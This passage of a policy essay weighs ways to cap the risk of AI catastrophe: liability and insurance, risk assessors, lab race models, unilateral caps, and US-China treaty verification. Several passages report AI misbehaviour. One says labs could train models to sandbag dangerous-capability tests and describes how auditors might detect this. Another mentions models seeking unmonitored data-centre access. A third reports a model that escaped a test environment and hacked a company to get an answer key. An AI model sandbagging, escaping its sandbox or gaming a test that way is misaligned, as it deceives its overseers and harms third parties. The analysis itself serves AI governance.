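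The damage from a catastrophe could be far larger than any company's value. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing that much damage. The expected damage is $160 billion, but a company worth $1.25 trillion can't pay more than it is worth, so its expected payment is only $12.5 billion. It would therefore turn down a $50 billion safety measure that removed the risk, even though the measure would prevent more than three times that much in expected damage.

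After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue or collect a fine. The company would lose its own future, but the labs in Gan's model already take that loss into account and still race.

A penalty for breaking a cap has one advantage over liability for a disaster because the government can impose it before anything goes wrong, while the company still exists and a court can still order it to pay.

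### Can liability or insurance do the job instead?

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. Victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless or that the AI model was defective. The bill would apply when an AI model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, causes $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure.

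Strict liability would help victims who can't find out what happened inside a lab. The bill would also void contracts that make a developer's customers cover its liability, closing one way to push the cost of safety onto other businesses. But in the pandemic example, strict liability only makes it more certain that the company pays its $12.5 billion on average. It can't raise that figure, because the company has no more money. A lab that breaks the cap also pays nothing under strict liability if no disaster follows.

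Mandatory insurance would make a lab pay for the risk of a disaster every month, before any disaster happens. Suppose the law requires a lab to carry $100 billion of cover, and an insurer puts the chance of a claim for the full amount at 1 percent a month. Before the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be $1 billion a month. A lab that halved the risk would save $500 million a month.

The usual objection to insurance is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers can more than offset this by making companies pay part of each loss, charging riskier companies more, monitoring them, and refusing to cover the worst. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research.

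Competition between insurers can weaken safety in much the same way as competition between labs. Trout cites work by the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz on insurers that charged too little to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply only superficially and hide information.

Trout's remedy is a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which the companies it insures would own together. Labs would be legally required to have cover for catastrophes, which ordinary policies typically exclude, and could not meet the requirement by setting up their own insurance companies. With only one insurer, labs couldn't shop around for a lenient one. But a mutual would have to be strict with the labs that own it, and each lab would want to be treated more leniently than the others.

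An insurer needs an estimate of the risk, as a regulator does, but it loses money if its estimate is too low, so it has a reason to question a company's optimism. It has no such reason when the risk is extinction, because it would never pay the claim. Insurance could reduce the risk of extinction only where the same precautions also prevent disasters that people survive.

Friedman proposes that if a lab causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the other frontier labs should have to cover the rest. The proposal is based on the funds that US states use to pay policyholders when an insurance company fails.

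Each lab would then have a financial reason to watch its rivals. Friedman expects labs to agree on safety practices, share tools for controlling AI systems and perhaps form a mutual to insure each other, as many large American law firms have done. Watching rivals could support a cap by making breaches more likely to be detected, because engineers at a rival lab may recognise a suspiciously fast advance before an assessor does.

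A lab might take more risks if it expected its rivals to pay for the damage. Friedman's main answer is that the rivals would pay only after the lab responsible had lost everything it could. The public already bears any loss beyond that point, so making rivals pay would shift that loss to other labs, which at least have some power to prevent the risk.

How much a lab owes would depend on its riskiness, which Friedman suggests estimating from its compute, model size and AI revenue. Those measure a lab's size more than its caution, so a careful lab could owe as much as a reckless one of the same size. A careful lab that expects a rival's disaster to bankrupt it might even conclude that it has less to lose by racing.

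The AI industry couldn't cover the largest losses either. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Together with OpenAI's $1.25 trillion, that is about a sixth of what the pandemic cost the United States. Liability and insurance can make labs more careful about disasters of up to a few trillion dollars, but they can't replace a cap on the risk of extinction.

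### Measuring an event that has never happened

A government can punish a breach only if it can detect it. Under the AI Futures Project's cap, it would rely on outside assessors to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

Published estimates of the risk vary widely. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of over 2,500 AI experts. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an extinction-level event was 5 percent, and a tenth of them said at least 25 percent. Amodei has put the risk of catastrophe between 10 and 25 percent, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton puts it above 50 percent.

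Suppose the 5 and 50 percent estimates both referred to an 18-month takeoff with three equal labs. Each lab's hazard would then be about 0.1 percent a month under the first estimate and about 1.3 percent under the second. A cap of 1 percent a month would bind only if the second estimate is right.

People disagree partly because they are estimating different things. The AI Futures Project lists several points at which an assessor might say that AI has irreversibly taken control. An early one is when a company's chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, and a late one is when more than a billion people are dead. The Project prefers early definitions because governments may lose the power to intervene long before the late points are reached, but it expects early definitions to be harder to agree on.

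Experience will not quickly show which assessors are right. A lab with a 1 percent monthly risk of catastrophe has an 89 percent chance of getting through a year without one, and a lab with a 2 percent risk has a 79 percent chance, so a quiet year makes the lower estimate only slightly more believable. Smaller accidents would give assessors more evidence. The Project would like the law to set limits for a range of harms, from catastrophes up to extinction, and assessors could at least check their forecasts of the more common ones.

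Assessors could also look at how a company prepares. The Project suggests that companies may need plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, and for catching a model that tries to get unmonitored access to a data centre. An assessor can check whether such plans exist and whether staff would follow them, but would still have to use judgment to turn the answers into a monthly probability.

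A company might train its models to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities in order to mislead the assessors. The Project thinks auditors could probably detect this, for instance by training a model further on the tested tasks to reveal its full abilities, or by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of such training.

### Who sways the assessors?

When estimates differ, whether a lab is breaking the law can depend on how they are combined. Suppose the cap is 1 percent a month and three assessors put a lab's hazard at 0.1, 0.5 and 3 percent. The average is 1.2 percent, which is above the cap, but the median is 0.5 percent, which is below it.

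The AI Futures Project would use a weighted average of the assessors' estimates, so the highest estimate often matters most. In the example, the lab would gain almost nothing by persuading the most optimistic assessor to lower its estimate. Persuading the most pessimistic assessor to go from 3 to 2 percent would reduce the average to 0.87 percent and bring the lab within the legal cap.

Averaging the assessors' estimates also makes political misuse easier, because a hostile assessor can go as high as it likes while a lenient one can't go below zero. If two assessors say 0.5 percent, a third can put the lab over the limit by saying 2.1 percent. A government that wanted to punish a company would need to influence only one assessor. Using the middle estimate would make that harder, but it would also ignore a lone assessor that had found a real danger.

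The Project argues that corruption would be easier to catch under a compute quota. An official might take a bribe to overlook how a company uses its chips, but how the company used them would still be a fact that an investigator could discover.

Mistakes by honest assessors also make it harder to deter a lab. Suppose assessors catch half of the labs that exceed the cap, but also wrongly find one in five obedient labs in breach. Obeying then lowers a lab's chance of punishment by only 30 percentage points, from 50 to 20 percent. To outweigh a $300 billion gain from breaking the cap, the loss from punishment has to exceed $1,000 billion, instead of $600 billion if no obedient labs were punished.

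A regulator could allow for error by enforcing a lower limit than the one it wants. Suppose the true hazard is within a factor of three of the estimate about two-thirds of the time, and errors in either direction are equally likely. Suppose also that the errors follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that can be wrong by a multiple. To be 90 percent sure that the true hazard is below 1 percent a month, the regulator would then have to require an estimate below about 0.24 percent. If the true hazard were within a factor of two of the estimate that often, the limit would be 0.41 percent.

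Such a margin protects the public from estimates that are too low, but it takes time to achieve. In Gan's model of how fast labs can learn to be safe, going from 1 to 0.24 percent requires at least six more months of safety research. The margin also raises the cap's shadow price, so labs have more to gain by breaking the cap and the penalty has to be larger.

### When rivals can't see what a lab has built

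Labs use new models internally before releasing them, so outsiders may learn about an advance months late. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows how such a delay undermines restraint between two firms, each of which would race if it saw the other racing.

In this version of the model, a firm's new capability stays hidden for a fixed time, the lag. If one firm starts to race, its rival keeps to the safe pace until the lag ends. By then the first firm has a lead, which it keeps even if both race from then on. If the safe pace is half the racing pace, a one-year lag gives the cheating firm a lead worth half a year of racing.

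The table gives the longest lag at which restraint is still an equilibrium, calculated from the paper's formula with the same invented values as the earlier two-firm example.

| Hazard above the safety threshold | Longest lag that allows restraint |
|---|---|
| 5 percent a year | None |
| 5.5 percent | 6 months |
| 6 percent | 1 year |
| 7.5 percent | 2.6 years |
| 10 percent | 5.8 years |
| 15 percent or more | Any |

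If the hazard is barely high enough to make restraint worthwhile, a lag of a few months can cause restraint to break down. If the hazard is 10 percent a year, restraint can survive a lag of more than five years, because a race would be so dangerous that the lead isn't worth having. Both firms racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, so greater openness makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

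The model assumes that a hidden capability earns nothing and endangers nobody until the firm deploys it. If training and internal use are dangerous too, a cheating firm takes on the risk before it earns any profit, which makes cheating somewhat less attractive. But the public would then face a danger that neither the rival nor the government could see.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag, and that a firm may benefit from committing to reveal its progress. But the evaluators would have to tell someone who can respond. If they had to keep everything they saw confidential, the rival wouldn't learn of the advance any sooner.

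The AI Futures Project thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to check how companies use their compute if the penalties were harsh, though it would still prefer auditors inside the company. AI systems could do some of the auditing without leaking trade secrets, because auditors can wipe the systems' memory afterwards.

### Making a breach less profitable

A government can also make a lab more likely to obey by reducing what the lab gains from a breach. If the winner of a race had to share half its prize, a gain of $300 billion might fall to $150 billion. With a 50% chance of detection, the loss needed to deter a breach would then fall from $600 billion to $300 billion.

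In the windfall clause that Bova and colleagues study, firms voluntarily pledge part of the winner's profits to good causes. Suppose the leading firm in the race between teams that cut safety to get ahead has a capability lead of 0.25, and each firm regards a rival's win as no better than a disaster. Without a pledge, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.25, and its expected payoff is also 0.25.

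Now suppose all the firms have pledged 86 percent of the prize to causes they value half as much as their own profits. The runner-up then benefits if the leader wins safely, so it is less willing to risk a disaster to overtake. The leader can therefore choose complete safety. It keeps 14 percent of the prize and values the donation at another 43 percent, so its payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.57.

In this model, the clause reduces the risk of disaster because firms that value the causes the winner donates to mind losing less. If the firms cared nothing for those causes, the pledge would shrink the prize without changing how they race. With three firms and a pledge of half the prize, the risk would then stay at 75 percent. If they valued donations half as much as profits, it would fall to 63 percent. Paying part of the prize to the losing firms might therefore work better than giving it to charity,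 since a firm can be expected to value its own income.

Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no firm gives up profits alone. They also find that firms would rarely want to leave after learning who is ahead. It is less certain that the winner would pay. They note that a firm with enormous profits might gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings. A government trying to collect a fine from the winner of an AI race would face the same danger.

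Publishing research goes further than sharing profits because it removes the lead itself. In Gan's model, publishing all capability findings immediately slows the labs to the pace of the common rule. It would also make breaking the cap pointless, since the extra research would help a lab's rivals as much as the lab itself.

If findings came out three months late instead, and no lab could get further ahead than that, the leader would have a 39 percent chance of winning the prize against two equal rivals, compared with 33 percent if all three labs were level. A short delay would therefore restore only a small part of the contest. Secrecy is a bigger problem, because a lab that read everyone else's findings and hid its own could build a much longer lead. A duty to publish is another rule that a lab could gain by breaking, and Gan does not claim that labs would follow it without enforcement.

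Auditing how much compute a lab spends on safety would not have the same effect, because an audit doesn't publish findings or reduce the lead. Publication also gives the findings to foreign developers. Gan points out that a scheme meant only for domestic labs would need some way to keep foreigners from getting the results, which is difficult once several companies and all their researchers have them.

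## Does a cap hold when some rivals are not bound by it?

A government can cap only the developers within its reach, and a company's self-imposed limit binds only that company. The effect of either limit depends on how rivals not bound by it respond.

Gan calculates that if one of three racing labs cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of its compute, the level a common rule would set, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. Total risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would achieve. Smaller cuts by one lab follow the same pattern.

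| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 percent | 35 percent | 57 percent | 6 percent |
| 5 percent | 44 percent | 65 percent | 40 percent |
| 10 percent | 46 percent | 68 percent | 52 percent |

Most of the fall in the top row comes from the restrained lab's own hazard. If its rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the risk would have been about 61 percent, so their slowing accounts for only 4 of the 18 points. (Gan does not report this figure or those in the next paragraph, but they follow from the paper's equations.)

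The lab that holds back finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 percent to about 1 percent. Its expected payoff drops by roughly a fifth, even though it is more likely to survive. Each rival's payoff more than doubles.

### When do rivals slow down?

When one lab falls behind, the others are more likely to win. With fewer serious competitors, a month's head start also raises a lab's odds by more, which encourages speed. But each remaining lab expects to earn more if it survives, so it would lose more in a catastrophe, and that encourages caution.

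Gan finds that when one lab slows slightly, its rivals slow too if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins, where N is the number of labs. With three labs, the threshold is 3 times that amount. Gan assumes a prize of exactly that size, so a slight slowdown by one lab leaves the others' pace unchanged. With four labs, the threshold rises to 8 times, and the same prize would give rivals a reason to speed up.

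The condition is easier to meet when a lab drops out of contention. By the same equations, the two remaining labs then slow down if the prize is worth more than what each keeps anyway.

A cap that covers two of the three labs reduces risk far more than one that covers a single lab. Suppose two labs keep their research at 0.06 percent of their compute and the third is free to choose. The free lab would be so far ahead that extra speed would add little to its chance of winning, while its own research would still endanger it. It would therefore cut its research to about 4 percent of its compute. Total risk would fall to about 17 percent, which achieves more than four fifths of the reduction from a common rule. Gan does not work out this case either. The estimate assumes that the free lab fears a catastrophe as much as the others do and trusts them to stay slow for the whole takeoff.

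Even the two bound labs would be better off than in an open race, because they would be much more likely to survive. But the free lab would win the prize about 86 percent of the time. If the bound labs were American and the free one Chinese, a US official might accept the calculation and still reject the cap. The objection that America cannot pause because China won't is partly about who wins, which a lower risk of catastrophe doesn't address.

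### Company pledges and pauses

Several AI companies have safety frameworks that let them loosen their safeguards if a rival releases a risky model. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy and dropped an unconditional commitment to pause.

A clause that lets a lab relax its safety limits after a rival's risky release spares a careful lab from giving up its position for a small reduction in danger. But it also lets the least careful company set the standard, since one such release could give every rival with that clause a reason to relax. A legal cap, by contrast, would still bind the other labs after one breached it.

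OpenAI paused training in August and September 2026 and shelved a planned release, though no law required it to. Earlier that summer, one of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company in search of an answer key. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discusses the incident in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in July.

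These pauses are good evidence that a leading lab will stop briefly voluntarily, but much weaker evidence that it would accept the delay a cap might require. In Gan's model, a lab that arrives a month late loses less than 2 percentage points of its chance at the prize, while a lab that is the only one to follow the common rule loses nearly all of its chance.

OpenAI said the September pause hurt its competitive position, but the pause evidently didn't ruin the company, which was seeking funding at a $1.25 trillion valuation in November.

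### A cap that moves with China

The AI Futures Project would account for foreign competition in setting the cap, starting from the level of risk the US could achieve alone while staying ahead of China. If China adopted similar rules, the US could respond in kind, and if China accelerated, the US could loosen the cap.

The Project puts the American lead at 4 to 8 months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped, because much of China's progress comes from American work. Chinese companies use algorithms that American labs discovered and train their models on the outputs of American models, a method known as distillation.

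A moving limit can still be a hard constraint on American labs if only China's progress can move it. At any given moment, each lab faces a fixed limit that it cannot pay to raise. But the public no longer has a guaranteed maximum level of risk. The limit would probably loosen when Chinese labs came close to matching American ones, which may well be late in the takeoff, when each extra step is most dangerous.

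American labs could also loosen the cap indirectly. They would have a reason to exaggerate Chinese progress, just as they would have a reason to persuade assessors that their own models are safe. Worse, if a lab's poor security let China steal its models, China would progress faster and the lab's own cap would loosen. The government could counter both problems by having an agency with no commercial stake measure China's progress under a published rule, and by tightening the cap for any lab that lets its models leak.

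A moving cap might also restrain China. If Chinese leaders expect the US to speed up whenever they do, they gain less by accelerating. Two firms keep to a safe pace for the same reason in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In both cases, each side must be able to see what the other is doing.

### Would slowing the leader slow the follower?

Opponents of a unilateral limit say it lets rivals take the lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute's warning that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

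The AI Futures Project replies that a US limit would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less to steal. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate at home first and then invite China to match its rules.

*Agreements Have a Clock* puts the disagreement into an equation. It extends Gan's takeoff model to a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind:

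follower's monthly progress = own research + 0.106 × gap

The gap is the difference in capability between the leader and the follower, and the second term is diffusion, meaning everything the follower learns from the leader. At the start, the leader at full speed covers about 1.2 percent of the capability range each month, and the follower covers about 0.76 percent. The follower's own research supplies only 0.14 percentage points of that, and diffusion supplies the rest, or 81 percent of its progress.

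If the leader stops, the follower keeps gaining but has less and less left to copy, so it takes 12 months to close a six-month gap. Slowing the leader does slow the follower, as the Project argues, but the follower still catches up. The model isn't evidence for the Project's estimate of a year, because the diffusion rate was chosen to match it. Nobody has measured the 81 percent directly.

In the same paper, when the follower keeps racing, a monthly risk cap on the leader lowers the leader's own probability of causing a catastrophe but raises the world's probability of one. The cap slows the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff, which lets the follower catch up at a high and dangerous level of capability. The paper also assumes that the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's.

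A compute quota does better on this point because it spreads the delay over the whole takeoff. A risk cap gains time late in the takeoff, which is why the AI Futures Project prefers it. That timing is an advantage if all the leading developers are under the cap, but if a follower is still racing, the extra time comes when that follower is most dangerous.

The US could make its cap safer by giving the follower less to copy. In the model, cutting diffusion or slowing the follower's own research lengthens the catch-up time. The AI Futures Project argues that American companies are far from secure against state hackers, so if these companies race to build superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately. Slowing down while improving security could leave the US with a longer lead than racing would.

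### Why states might race towards ruin

These calculations take China's choice as given. Two formal models ask what states would choose for themselves, and reach nearly opposite answers.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two states compete to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I and wins a prize V if the system is safe, which happens with probability π. If the system is not safe, both states lose D. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

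leader = πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = −(1 − π)D

As an invented example, suppose V is 30, D is 100, I is 10 and π is 80 percent. The leader's expected payoff is then −6 and the follower's is −20. Each state expects to lose even if it deploys first, but it expects to lose 14 more if it comes second, so each tries to deploy first.

If D doubles to 200, the payoffs become −26 and −40. Both states are much worse off, but the difference is still 14 because D cancels out.

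With D at 100, a state would rather lead than follow whenever the prize is worth more than 12.5, but it can expect to gain from deployment only when the prize is worth more than 37.5. The suicide region lies between those values. With D at 200, the upper boundary rises to 62.5 and the lower one stays at 12.5.

Fear of catastrophe can even make a state hurry. Suppose a state believes that its rival's system would be safe only 70 percent of the time. It now expects a payoff of −30 if the rival goes first, so the advantage of leading rises from 14 to 24. The paper calls the added 10 a "saviour premium". This part of the advantage does grow with D, so a state that worries most about disaster and trusts its rival least has the strongest reason to rush.

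The calculation leaves out the possibility that both states wait. If mutual waiting is worth zero to each, a state that expected its rival to wait would also wait, because deploying would give it −6. In a single round with the example's numbers, mutual waiting is therefore stable throughout the suicide region, where by definition the leader loses by deploying. The race follows from the paper's assumption that the rival will deploy.

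The paper finds that monitoring could change this. If a state can verify that its rival is years from being able to deploy, it no longer has to pre-empt that rival and can weigh the danger properly. But monitoring may also do harm, because a state that sees its rival about to succeed could rush out an unsafe system.

For that reason, the paper proposes combining monitoring with a shared prize. In its example, if the loser received 40 percent of the prize, neither state would have an incentive to deploy until the prize outweighed the combined danger to both. But it is hard to see who would make a winning superpower hand over the loser's share.

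### Why states might prefer to pause

Roussel and colleagues argue in a preprint, not yet peer reviewed, that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve each state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI. A pausing state puts safety first and avoids that risk, but it develops more slowly and wins less often.

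A safe win is worth 1. If the winner takes everything, losing to a safe rival is worth 0. In a catastrophe, each state loses C, which may be greater than 1.

Suppose the states are equally capable. If both pause, each wins half the time and can expect 0.5. In the version of the model where capability largely settles who wins, a state that races against a paused rival wins 82 percent of the time. Its expected payoff is:

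0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

This is below 0.5 when C is more than about 1.6. Above that value, neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause. Once a race is under way, a state must be much more afraid to stop, because pausing alone gives up most of its chance of winning. It will pause alone only when C exceeds about 8.9.

The table gives the stable outcomes, calculated from the paper's formulas, at four values of C. In the last column, the leading state would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice.

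| Cost of catastrophe, C | Two equal states | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

When C is 2 and one state is well ahead, the case resembles a unilateral American cap. The leader is confident enough to put safety first even though its rival races. The follower races because its chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 percent.

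In both models, a smaller gap between winning and losing makes a pause easier. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of a win, the thresholds for equal states fall from 1.6 to 0.8 and from 8.9 to 5.9.

Whether a cap holds depends on how governments perceive C. Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see the danger as large, and cite opinion polls, the new AI safety institutes and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. None of this shows that a government values avoiding catastrophe several times as much as winning. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary refused to pause, which suggests that at least one influential official doesn't value it that highly, or doesn't believe China does.

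### Which assumptions decide it?

The models differ mainly on whether one state can reduce the danger by holding back. In *Strategic Preemption*, it can't. In the moratorium model, a state that pauses alone against an equal rival still wins 18 percent of the time, and wins safely, so its pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15 percent to about 12 percent.

Because of that small reduction, a large enough C can stop the race. If a paused state had no chance of winning, a mutual race would be stable however terrible the catastrophe, as in *Strategic Preemption*. A mutual pause would also be stable if C were large enough. In both papers, therefore, states can race even though each would prefer a joint pause, because neither has reason to believe the other will hold back.

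In both models, states also face a starker choice than they would under a cap, which would let them keep developing AI, but more safely and slowly. Roussel and colleagues leave this middle option for later work and expect it to be rational only under very specific circumstances. Neither model includes the companies, elections and ministries that shape a government's choice. For example, a president who faces re-election in two years may worry more about losing the lead than about a catastrophe that might come in ten years.

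### What would an international cap need?

A treaty that capped risk directly would face all the problems of estimating risk that a domestic cap does, and the US and China would also have to trust the same estimates. The AI Futures Project expects agreeing on outside auditors to be harder for the two governments than for the US alone. Finke (2026) writes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a treaty's conditions are usually harder to verify the more closely they match the real danger.

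A treaty could instead limit something that inspectors can count and leave each country to apply its own risk cap. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US-China agreement, divides responsibility similarly. According to 80,000 Hours, each country would regulate its own companies and the others would be able to check this, with no global regulator.

Under Plan A, the two countries agree in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes a verified pause in which each side would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Training could take place only in audited clusters. Labs would also open up their research, sharing "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo put it in Axios' *First look*.

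Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99 percent of the world's AI computing power sits in large data centres that countries could declare. It estimates that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that later equipment would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. It expects that a secret project using smuggled chips would be too small to keep up with projects run in the open. These estimates come from people who want the plan adopted, and they put the chance of anything like it happening at only 5 to 20 percent.

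Verifiers would have to deal with governments, which can tamper with hardware or supply chains in ways that a company probably wouldn't. The AI Futures Project therefore wants early work on physical devices such as network taps, which record the traffic between chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that published research on verification could also serve as a guide for evaders.

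Any treaty also has to say how a country may leave. Finke reviewed agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, and found that they mostly deal with one country's withdrawal and that none specifies conditions that would end the treaty entirely. For a limit on training compute, Finke recommends four months' notice, because a country outside the treaty might suddenly acquire enough chips to compete, and the signatories would need to be free to respond before it finished building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months.

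Notice periods don't help against a country that cheats in secret. For that case, *Agreements Have a Clock* calculates how much time the victim would have to respond. The less time there is, the more monitoring is needed to deter cheating, and each country will join only if its gains from the agreement exceed the cost of that monitoring.

Even if both sides comply with a pause, the time the follower would need to catch a stopped leader shrinks because both keep adding chips. It falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. In the paper's example, monitoring becomes too expensive once this time drops below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9. If the countries also carry out matched safety research that each can verify, cooperation lasts until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement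 is not worth signing.

Countries that are closer together in AI development have less time. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months and require about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These figures depend on assumed payoffs for each country, and the paper assumes in every case that the leader would take 12 months to break away.

Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months, about twice as long as the best of these cases. To address the growth in chips, the plan would let each side destroy the computing power that the other had built since signing the deal, if the deal collapsed. They could do this either with remote kill switches or by attacking data centres in third countries. The US might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, so that each side could destroy the other's data centres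 without attacking its home territory.
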